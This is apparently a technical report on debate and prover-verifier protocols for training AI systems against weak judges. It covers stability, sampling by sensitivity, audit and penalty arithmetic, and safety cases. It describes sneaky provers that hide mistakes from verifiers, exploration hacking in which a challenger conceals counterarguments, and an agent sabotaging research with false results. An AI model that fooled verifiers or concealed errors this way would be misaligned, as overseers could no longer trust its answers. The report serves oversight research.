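Suppose the defender says that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the smaller prime factor. The challenger says that exactly one interval contains a factor, and gives "no factor here" a probability of 0.9 for every interval. If the defender picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. It can gain on average only if it knows something about where the factor is. If neither side can find the flaw, the challenger wins, because the defender is now the one who has to be specific.

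The general proof builds the challenger's probabilities by repeated correction. It starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If a test based on the defender's abilities can, on average, distinguish these probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test reveals. After a limited number of corrections, no such test is left, so the defender has almost nothing to gain by objecting.

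Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a challenger of modest size exists, but not that training would find it. The challenger's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so each split has to be small. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The guarantee holds only on average over the questions, so a false answer to a particular question may still escape detection.

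### Stability

A dishonest challenger could use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose a claim is true because ten subclaims are all true. The challenger says that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This denies the claim with certainty, but the challenger's probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. After three such levels, its error on the final question is 0.001, which a human judgement will hardly ever reveal.

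Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the defender's split to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors depend on one another. If the conclusion is that ten subclaims are all true, ρ is 10.

The first version of the theorem had an error, which the July 2026 version corrects. The old definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the new one uses each subclaim's overall probability of error. In the example, each subclaim has a 10% chance of being false overall, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. A definition that covered only small conditional errors would leave out this attack.

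The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a challenger exposed in a late round loses more than it gained earlier. Take ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting. A challenger that denies a true claim with certainty gains 1/256 at the start. At each level, an honest defender then picks the subclaim on which the challenger is furthest from the truth. The challenger must either keep its probabilities consistent between levels, which carries a large enough error down to the human judgement, or be penalized for the inconsistency along the way. Either way, it loses at least 1/64 on average in later rounds, so denying the claim leaves it at least 3/256 worse off.

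An honest defender with a ρ-stable argument and d levels of splitting earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. A defender that often lies earns less, provided the challenger is good enough. Stability is a matter of degree, because a larger ρ shrinks the difference between the two defenders' rewards, and training then needs more debates to detect it.

The defender also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. If it knows only the overall answer, as with a theorem it believes but can't prove, it will lose when the challenger questions the subclaims.

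### Sample the subclaims

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the probabilities with a simpler procedure:

1. The defender splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must imply the defender's overall answer.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the defender's list. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, the defender loses at once.
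3. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
4. After d levels, a person judges the subclaim that is left. The defender wins if its answer matches the person's.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, the challenger gives each subclaim a weight, making the sum of all the weights as small as possible while keeping a total weight of at least 1 on any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. That smallest sum is the sensitivity. If the defender's list is correct, it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable.

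The challenger picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the overall answer is false, correcting the wrong subclaims would change the conclusion, so they have a combined weight of at least 1. When the total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ, the challenger therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not know which ones are wrong.

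Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so at least 17 of the defender's 66 entries are wrong. The challenger gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. An entry picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 1/4.

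If the defender says only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong entry is enough to reverse the conclusion. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and a random pick may find the wrong entry only one time in 50.

The differences multiply when each paper's soundness depends on 99 further items, and each of those depends on 99 more. The table assumes the same margin at all three levels and rounds the first case's sensitivity up to 4.

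| What the defender says at each level | Wrong entries needed for a false conclusion | Sensitivity | Cost factor at depth 3 | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support the claim, and 50 are needed | 17 | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 support the claim, and 50 are needed | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| all 99 support the claim, and 99 are needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

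The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 branches. Sampling therefore saves no work over checking them all when every item must be true, but it saves more than 99.9% of the work with a two-thirds majority.

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the claim also requires one key trial to be sound. If the challenger gives that trial a weight of 1, the total rises to about 4.9 and the challenger examines the trial in about one debate in five, compared with one in 100 if it picked evenly from all 100 items. The single-prover protocol that checks a random sample of an expert's verdicts corresponds to equal weights, so it would lack this advantage.

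Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works for each question individually, and that each side does best by playing honestly whatever the other side does. An honest defender with a stable argument always wins. Their proof doesn't need a challenger whose size grows with 2^(3q), but calculating the weights for a complicated rule can become a large computation, since 99 subclaims can produce more than 10²⁹ sets to consider. For a majority vote the number of sets doesn't matter, because all the supporting papers get the same weight.

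The rules have to limit both sensitivity and depth. In the RSA-2048 debate, a defender that splits the range into two intervals at each level has a sensitivity of 2, which is within a limit of 4. But it needs about 1,024 levels to reach a question that the judge can settle. If the rules allow ten levels, the defender ends with an interval of around 2¹⁰¹⁴ numbers, which no judge can search. If it uses enough intervals per level to finish in ten levels, its sensitivity exceeds the limit.

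| Protocol | What the honest defender must do | What the honest challenger must do | Truths it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | write out the whole argument in steps a person could check | redo the computation and find a wrong step | those whose full argument is too long |
| Prover-estimator debate | find a stable split and answer every subclaim | give probabilities that the defender can't tell from the truth | those without a stable split that the defender can answer |
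| Sampling by sensitivity | find a stable split and answer every subclaim | calculate the weights and pick at random | the same |

### Why no protocol of this kind does better

Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no protocol can avoid the factor of ρ^d in human judgements. Their proof lets the checker see the entire tree of subclaims, get help from an honest challenger, and exchange any messages with the defender. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε still needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human judgements. For the 50-of-99 case at depth 3, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 100,000.

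The proof extends the earlier argument about reversing one of an expert's 1,000 verdicts. For any plan of questioning, the checker rarely asks about some set of human verdicts whose reversal changes the final answer.

The result treats human judgement as an oracle, or black box. It also assumes that all the final questions are different, since one verdict could otherwise settle many branches. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption. Sum-check shows how much this could help, because its verifier has the formula and can evaluate it at points that match no ordinary question. But they think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in the same way, so a useful relaxation would have to be weaker. Better protocols might also exploit the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the defender, which their protocol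 hardly uses.

### True claims that stay free

These protocols don't force a truth if every argument that the defender can find for it is unstable. The sampling protocol can even favour the denial. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A learner that says so exceeds the sensitivity limit of 4 and loses every time. A learner that denies the claim can pass the limit by saying that 66 papers fail to support it. Of those 66 entries, 17 are wrong, so a single debate catches the lie only about 26% of the time. In the earlier condition for a denial to lose, e is now larger than f × v, so a penalty after each single debate pushes the learner towards the false answer. With 20 debates per answer, the lie is caught more than 99% of the time, but the truth still loses every time, so the penalty doesn't push the learner towards it.

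Some questions have a stable argument for only one answer. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all its 1,000 clauses are. If clause 437 is bad, a learner can prove the contract faulty by naming that clause, and the conclusion has a sensitivity of 1. A learner that calls the same contract acceptable needs all 1,000 clauses to be good, so it loses at once. Training therefore forces the truth about faulty contracts, as long as the learner can find the bad clause. A learner that truthfully calls a contract acceptable loses in the same way, although it would also lose by claiming that a good clause is bad. The imbalance resembles the one between 91 and 89, where factor pairs could prove a number composite but never prime.

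Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that rejecting unstable arguments is the safe choice. Their protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable, and rejecting both is better than accepting both. They also argue that human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust any conclusion that depends on getting many of them exactly right. Li and colleagues make the same point about a majority that depends on one paper. The defender needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones exist, so training should teach it to look for that one.

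Sometimes a defender can make an argument stable by adding evidence. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that writes software supplies many tests, which together support the program even if the challenger doubts each one. They also suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The defence is convincing for literature reviews, where a bare majority means little. It is weaker for contracts and programs, where one mistake can matter a great deal and there is often no formal proof that the document is free of mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves motivated debate in their 2024 paper with contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma had cost millions of dollars. For such documents, a designer may have to return to the protocol that writes everything out and accept its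 limit on length.

### When assumed hardness fails

None of the three protocols' guarantees assumes that a particular problem is hard. But hardness determines which truths the challenger fails to enforce in practice, and a problem that everyone considers hard may turn out not to be. If someone found a fast way to factor, the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 would stop working, and training could penalise the false answer. By contrast, the hashes and signatures that protect the single-prover protocols rely on the liar's problem staying hard. If it became easy, training could no longer force truths that it had forced before. A designer should therefore note, for each assumption, whether it protects the verifier or hampers the challenger.

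The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows that a widely used assumption can fail. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that the hypothesis dated from 1999 and supported many other hardness results, such as an exponential lower bound on the time needed to find the largest group of mutually linked points in a network. The refutation removes the support for all these results and disproves some of them. The network bound is false because that search can be rewritten as 3SAT problems whose number of variables is proportional to the number of points.

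OpenAI's algorithm gives challengers no practical benefit so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better version just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

P versus NP remains open, but the case for P ≠ NP is stronger than for many other assumptions. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft from two years earlier, which notes that failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are not mathematical evidence that none exists. The draft's author finds it more compelling that a fast algorithm for SAT would also give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. The conjecture that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers on a list add up to zero, is hard has less support of this kind, because only about 15 to 20 problems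 are known to be equivalent to 3SUM.

If P equaled NP and we had a practical algorithm for solving NP problems, a challenger could find any written refutation short enough for the verifier to read, so it could easily expose the false answer about RSA-2048. But a prover could also find the secret keys behind the signatures and forge whatever verdicts it needed.

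## Set the rewards so that a false answer costs something

When a defender falsely claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, one sampled debate exposes the lie about a quarter of the time. Whether that is enough to force a truthful answer depends on how often debates happen, how large the penalty is, and how much the learner gains by lying.

### The price of a denial

Suppose the challenger checks 5% of answers, a check exposes a false answer 25% of the time, and exposure costs the learner 10 points. On average, a false answer then costs

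0.05 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.125 points.

If the false answer also earns 0.2 points, perhaps because the people rating answers prefer it, lying earns more reward than telling the truth. Now suppose the challenger checks each selected answer twice, independently. A lie survives both checks with probability 0.75², so the chance of exposure rises to 0.4375 and the average penalty to about 0.22 points, just enough to outweigh the 0.2-point gain and force a true answer.

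The same number of checks penalizes false answers more if the challenger spreads them out. With one check on 10% of answers, a false answer loses 0.25 points on average. With two checks on 5% of answers, it loses less, because the second check sometimes finds a false answer that the first has already exposed. If both checks come from the same model and miss the same false answers, the second adds nothing and the average loss is 0.125 points.

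Checks also flag some true answers as false. If each check flags 2% of true answers, two checks flag about 4%. The gap between the average penalties for lying and for honesty then falls to just under 0.2 points, and lying again earns more reward on average than honesty. A third check raises the gap to 0.26. At these rates the gap is largest with ten checks, and each check after that adds more wrong flags than correct ones.

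Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove bounds for a person who accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. If a false claim passes each check at most 75% of the time, requiring eleven passes keeps the chance of accepting it below 5%, whatever strategy the prover uses. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, the person accepts it about 80% of the time under the same rule. In their model of fatigue, the person has a fixed amount of effort, so more checks leave less attention for each one. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each is much easier than judging the whole claim at once.

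### Who commits first

These sums use a fixed chance of exposure. When the verifier is a neural network in training, that chance changes as the prover and verifier adapt to each other. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, the verifier's reward rises with the probability it gives to the right answer. The prover's reward rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is right, so their interests conflict only when the claim is false.

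The games differ in who chooses a strategy first. Both players may commit at the same time, or one may commit first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response. The players may also see the question before or after they commit. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions and ask whether the equilibria are sound and complete:

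| Order of play | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both commit together, then see the question | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the question | no | no | the prover sends messages without information |
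| Verifier sees the question before it commits | no | no | the verifier adopts a rule for that one question |

The last and simplest failure occurs when the verifier already knows the number is 91. It can then adopt the rule "always say composite" and be right about 91 without learning to check factors.

A prover that commits to its strategy before the verifier does can lower its loss by sending useless messages. Suppose half the numbers are composite, and the prover's loss is always minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "composite", even when the number isn't composite. If the prover sends real factors whenever they exist, the verifier learns to give "composite" a probability of 99% when it sees them and 1% when it doesn't, so the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the prover sends the same meaningless pair every time, a verifier that can't solve the problem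 alone gives 50%, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. But if the verifier has already committed to multiplying the pair, the prover's best response is to send real factors when it has them.

Anil and colleagues tested this with small images, each containing one red or blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and at least 99% of the claims it accepted were true.

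They also trained verifiers with cooperative provers, which always argued for the right answer. These verifiers accepted every true claim too, but when the prover tried to mislead them, they rejected none of the false ones. Trusting the prover had always worked in training. High accuracy in training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier checks anything, since it may only have learned to recognise some feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with true claims.

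### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the final answer right. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

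Their alternative proceeds in rounds:

1. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. One large model plays two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
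3. Both models return to their starting weights, and the verifier trains again with the new solutions among its examples.

The reward that worked best first compares each solution's verifier score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average gains the difference if it fits the role and loses it otherwise. In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gets −0.8, while a correct one that scores slightly below average gets −1. This reward can push a learner away from a correct answer that it cannot explain to the verifier.

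Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, which worked less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without checking its maths.

Over successive rounds, new attackers needed more training to fool the verifier. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted every attack for the 8,000 steps tested. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped at both extremes.

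The contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws, but it is unsurprising because the training also produces a model that hides mistakes better.

The helpful prover ended up as easy to check as the original model and more accurate, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%.

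Every training problem also had a known final answer, which makes it an anchor in this report's terms. A designer with that many anchors could penalise false answers without a verifier. The verifier becomes useful if the trained system also writes checkable solutions to questions without known answers, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. A solver first learns to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and earns reward for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and tries to argue convincingly for a different one.

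| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The models were small. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

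Separating the solver from the translator is a drawback for anyone who wants to force beliefs, because nothing in this game penalises the solver. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for the wrong answer. In the ideal equilibrium, the verifier rejects the argument, which warns the user, but the solver keeps giving the same answer. To change that answer, the designer would also have to use the verdict to train the solver.

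### Verifiers that accept or reject everything

A verifier can also stop distinguishing true claims from false ones while it trains. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o-mini to judge Python programs with help from GPT-4o, and found that it drifted towards rejecting them. Half the programs were correct, and half had a subtle bug. In each of eight rounds, the models trained on the exchanges in which the verifier had judged correctly.

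That selection exaggerates any initial bias. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. Out of 100 of each, it correctly accepts 20 and correctly rejects 90, so only 18% of its next training examples are acceptances. Training on them makes it more likely to reject, and the next round is even more lopsided. This drift happened to verifiers working alone and to those judging debates. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's guess with the true verdict in some of the examples, the drift shrank greatly. The change had a small and mixed effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, but under every protocol it reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly ten times out of ten.

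Several signs can reveal a verifier of this kind:

- The share of claims it accepts drifts towards 0% or 100%, although the share of true claims has not changed.
- Its accuracy is no better than always giving the more common answer, which is 50% when true and false claims are equally frequent.
- It accepts almost no false claims but also misses many true ones, or it accepts every true claim and most false ones.
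- Its verdicts stay the same when someone replaces the proof with a random message or with a proof for a different question.
- It starts accepting false claims when someone freezes it and goes on training the prover.
- The answers it accepts are no more likely to be right than the ones it rejects. *Trust but Verify* uses this comparison to assess language models as verifiers, and in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues the result varied with the task and the pair of models.

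The fifth test matters most for a verifier that has learned to trust its prover, because that verifier can pass all the other tests as long as the prover stays honest.

### Models that prove their answers

A hand-written verifier can't drift, because training doesn't change it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove the answer to such a verifier. They tried this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A standard proof that 13 is the greatest common divisor of 91 and 65 consists of the numbers 3 and −4. The verifier checks that 13 divides both 91 and 65, and that 3 × 91 − 4 × 65 = 13. Every common divisor of 91 and 65 must divide the left side of that equation, so none can be larger than 13, and a wrong answer has no such proof.

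Amit and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The verifier is sound if, on every question, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model is verifiable if, on questions from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answers with average probability β. Together, these guarantee that the model answers correctly at least β − s of the time on that distribution. If β is 95% and s is 1%, the model is right at least 94% of the time.

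A user can check a particular answer by running the verifier on it, because the verifier has at least a 99% chance of rejecting a wrong answer. The average only describes the answers as a whole. If the model can't prove an answer, the user can ask again or look elsewhere.

Amit and colleagues train the model in two ways. In the first, it imitates records of successful proofs, which the designer can sometimes produce by working backwards. Pratt's certificates, for example, require factoring, which a designer can avoid by choosing the factors first, such as 2³ × 11, adding 1 to their product, and testing whether the result is prime. If it isn't, the designer tries other factors. The primes produced this way must resemble those the model will be given in use.

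In the second method, the model tries to prove its own answers, and training reinforces the attempts that the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of this method. In the method's basic form, the model changes only when the verifier accepts a proof. If the model never produces an acceptable proof for a question, neither a false answer nor an unproved true answer to it affects training. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with imitation, so that the model succeeds at least some of the time.

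### What an average guarantee leaves free

Learned verifiers usually come with average guarantees too. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labelled solutions are needed to learn a verifier. If a designer has a million candidate rules for checking solutions, and one of them is perfect, about 1,700 labelled solutions are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a rule that errs on at most 1% of similar solutions.

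That rule is unsafe if a model can try again. If the rule wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions, a model that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted. The real chance may be higher, because solutions revised after a rejection may no longer resemble the labelled ones. Reinforcement learning repeats this process at scale and rewards every solution the rule accepts.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal: on most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution. If each problem has only a few standard solutions and the verifier need accept only those, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. If a problem can have many correct solutions and the verifier must accept most of them after seeing one at random, the number can grow in proportion to the number of rules, so a million rules could require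 something like a million examples.

Even this stricter goal covers only most problems, and the exceptions can all fall in one category. A learner that is right 99.9% of the time can be wrong about every question in a category that makes up 0.1% of the total. The average penalty per lie is the same in that category as elsewhere, but its questions rarely come up in training, so the penalty is rarely applied. Under the first audit described above, a learner that lies about a question all 100 times it comes up is penalized 1.25 times on average and has a 28% chance of never being penalized.

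An average over the training questions also guarantees nothing about new kinds of questions. On those, the learner may lose its ability to prove its answers, but a sound hand-written verifier will still reject false answers. A learned verifier may fail along with the learner.

Averages are also misleading when one error can do far more harm than the others. Hammond and Adam-Day address this by making the prover's and verifier's losses depend on the questions where the verifier does worst. They prove that, with these losses, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first. They also show that a similar theorem by Anil and colleagues requires restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, and vice versa.

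Nobody can check every question to find the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that earns reward for finding a true claim and a false claim that the verifier misjudges. The audit would then choose questions the learner is likely to get wrong, which gives rare questions more attention than random sampling does. How much this helps depends on how well the third player searches.

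### From training to deployment

A learner that answers truthfully under these penalties may behave differently once it is in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show after training a system through debate. Its example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage that research with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

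The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium in which neither could do much better.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong.
3. Its error rate stays low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, it can't cause unacceptable harm.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, a challenger might conceal a counterargument from people by never raising it. The chance of finding a refutation then stays low, and a larger penalty for false answers won't raise it. One proposed test holds one debater fixed and keeps training the other. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well already. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

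The second claim needs stable arguments for most of the relevant questions and a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. It also depends on the human judgements at the end of each debate. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but if people consistently prefer a false answer, training rewards the learner for giving it. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so even a successful case would not show what the agent believes internally.

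For the third claim, debaters continue to dispute every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. This works only if the harm from a few errors is small enough to tolerate until the next update.

The fourth claim turns an error rate into a limit on harm. Suppose a run has 500 actions, the agent errs in 1% of them, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. An average run then has five errors, too few for sabotage, but a 1% average over 100 runs could also come from 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Retraining is supposed to stop such a run early, so how often the developers retrain matters as much as the average error rate. If they retrain after every 50 actions, the agent can complete the 20 bad ones before any penalty affects it.

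If a single action could cause great harm, the third and fourth claims both fail, because a penalty after the event comes too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, even in the low-stakes case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for justifying systems after development, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. For training against a restricted verifier, that would mean choosing the audit rate, the penalty and the retraining interval before training starts, based on how much harm the setting can tolerate.

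## Measure what a weak judge enforces

A developer can choose how often to audit a learner and how heavily to penalise it, but has to measure how well the judge tells true answers from false ones. The judge affects two quantities in the earlier condition for a denial to lose, s × (f × v − e) × L > g. The product f × v is the share of checked false answers that are rejected, and e is the share of checked true answers that are rejected.

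To estimate both, the developer takes questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and hides the answers from the learner, the challenger, the judge and anything else that affects training. At intervals, the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the hidden answers, preferably on questions that the learner has not trained on. If the answers influenced the rewards, they would act as anchors, and the developer could not tell what the judge had enforced by itself.

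### Two error rates

Suppose 600 of a learner's 1,000 answers are true, and the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 540 | 60 |
| False answers | 160 | 240 |

The judge is right 78% of the time. It rejects 10% of the true answers (the false rejection rate) and accepts 40% of the false ones (the false acceptance rate). If the judge sees every answer, f × v is 0.6 and e is 0.1, so the penalty has to be more than twice what the learner gains by the denial.

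A judge that accepted every answer would still judge 600 correctly, or 900 if 900 were true. But f × v and e would both be zero, so no penalty could force anything. The difference f × v − e, known in medical testing as Youden's J, is the most useful single number for a designer.

Published studies often use other measures. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on true and false answers and averages the two scores. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.375 in this example, because it scores nothing on false answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdict and truth, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table, read row by row, it is

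(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

or 0.53 here. It also depends on how many answers are true. If the learner improved until 90% of its answers were true and the judge kept the same error rates, the correlation would fall to 0.42, although the judge had not changed.

A verifier can have a high false acceptance rate even when most of the answers it accepts are right. In one test from *Trust but Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions before a weaker verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without any revision, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with roughly 54% of the rest. This difference helps someone decide which answers to trust, but the figures also imply that Haiku accepted about half of the wrong answers.

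### A single adviser for comparison

A judge may reach the right verdict without a challenger's help. To measure what the challenger adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In the original version, the experimenters choose the answer, so the consultant often has to defend a false one. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because a consultant may argue badly for an answer it would reject.

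Most debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 used reading questions. In the usual set-up, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show certified quotations to a judge who hasn't read it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help judges in 2022. Longer debates beat consultancy in 2023 when the judge couldn't see the story, and in 2024 debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same way. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Training the debaters had mixed effects. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports no significant gain in judge accuracy, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates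 With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a gain of about four percentage points.

These gains are hard to interpret because the judge hasn't read the story. Any relevant quotation gives the judge new information, so debate may have helped by supplying evidence rather than by improving the judge's checking.

### Judging without training

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw the whole problem. A strong model wrote a program or completed a grid puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The models were not trained on the verdicts, so the results concern only judging.

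| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% to 31% |
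| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% to 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairs that gained, the judge nearly always worked through the problem. In the other two, the judge checked less after hearing a critic and tended to summarise what the critic had said. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from them.

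*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) describes this as a capability threshold the judge must pass. The threshold depends on the subject, since the gpt-oss pair gained from debate on mathematics but not on code. A judge can also be too strong to benefit much. When a 122-billion-parameter judge replaced the 35-billion one on code, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed, but the larger judge did much better with a consultant alone. The experiments tested too few pairs to separate the two conditions from general ability.

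Most of the benefit came from fewer false acceptances. In the three pairs that improved, these fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points (apparently as a share of all verdicts), while false rejections hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Adding later rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time.

The judge may have improved mainly by copying a better critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics err more often on hard questions, so the judge might have done badly on those even without copying. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably deferring to the critic, even though it was prompted to verify the solution itself. The review of transcripts doesn't rule this out, because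 a judge can work through every step and still adopt the critic's verdict.

A commenter on the post objected that the debate wasn't adversarial because the critic could agree with a right answer, which made the set-up more like a grader with extra help than a contest between opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to train models under both these rules and zero-sum rules, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it rewards a judge for spreading its verdicts more evenly. The reply to this was stronger, since debate also scored higher on Youden's J in all five combinations of models and task that had shown a gain. On code, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, by 14.3 points, which raises f × v − e by about 0.29.

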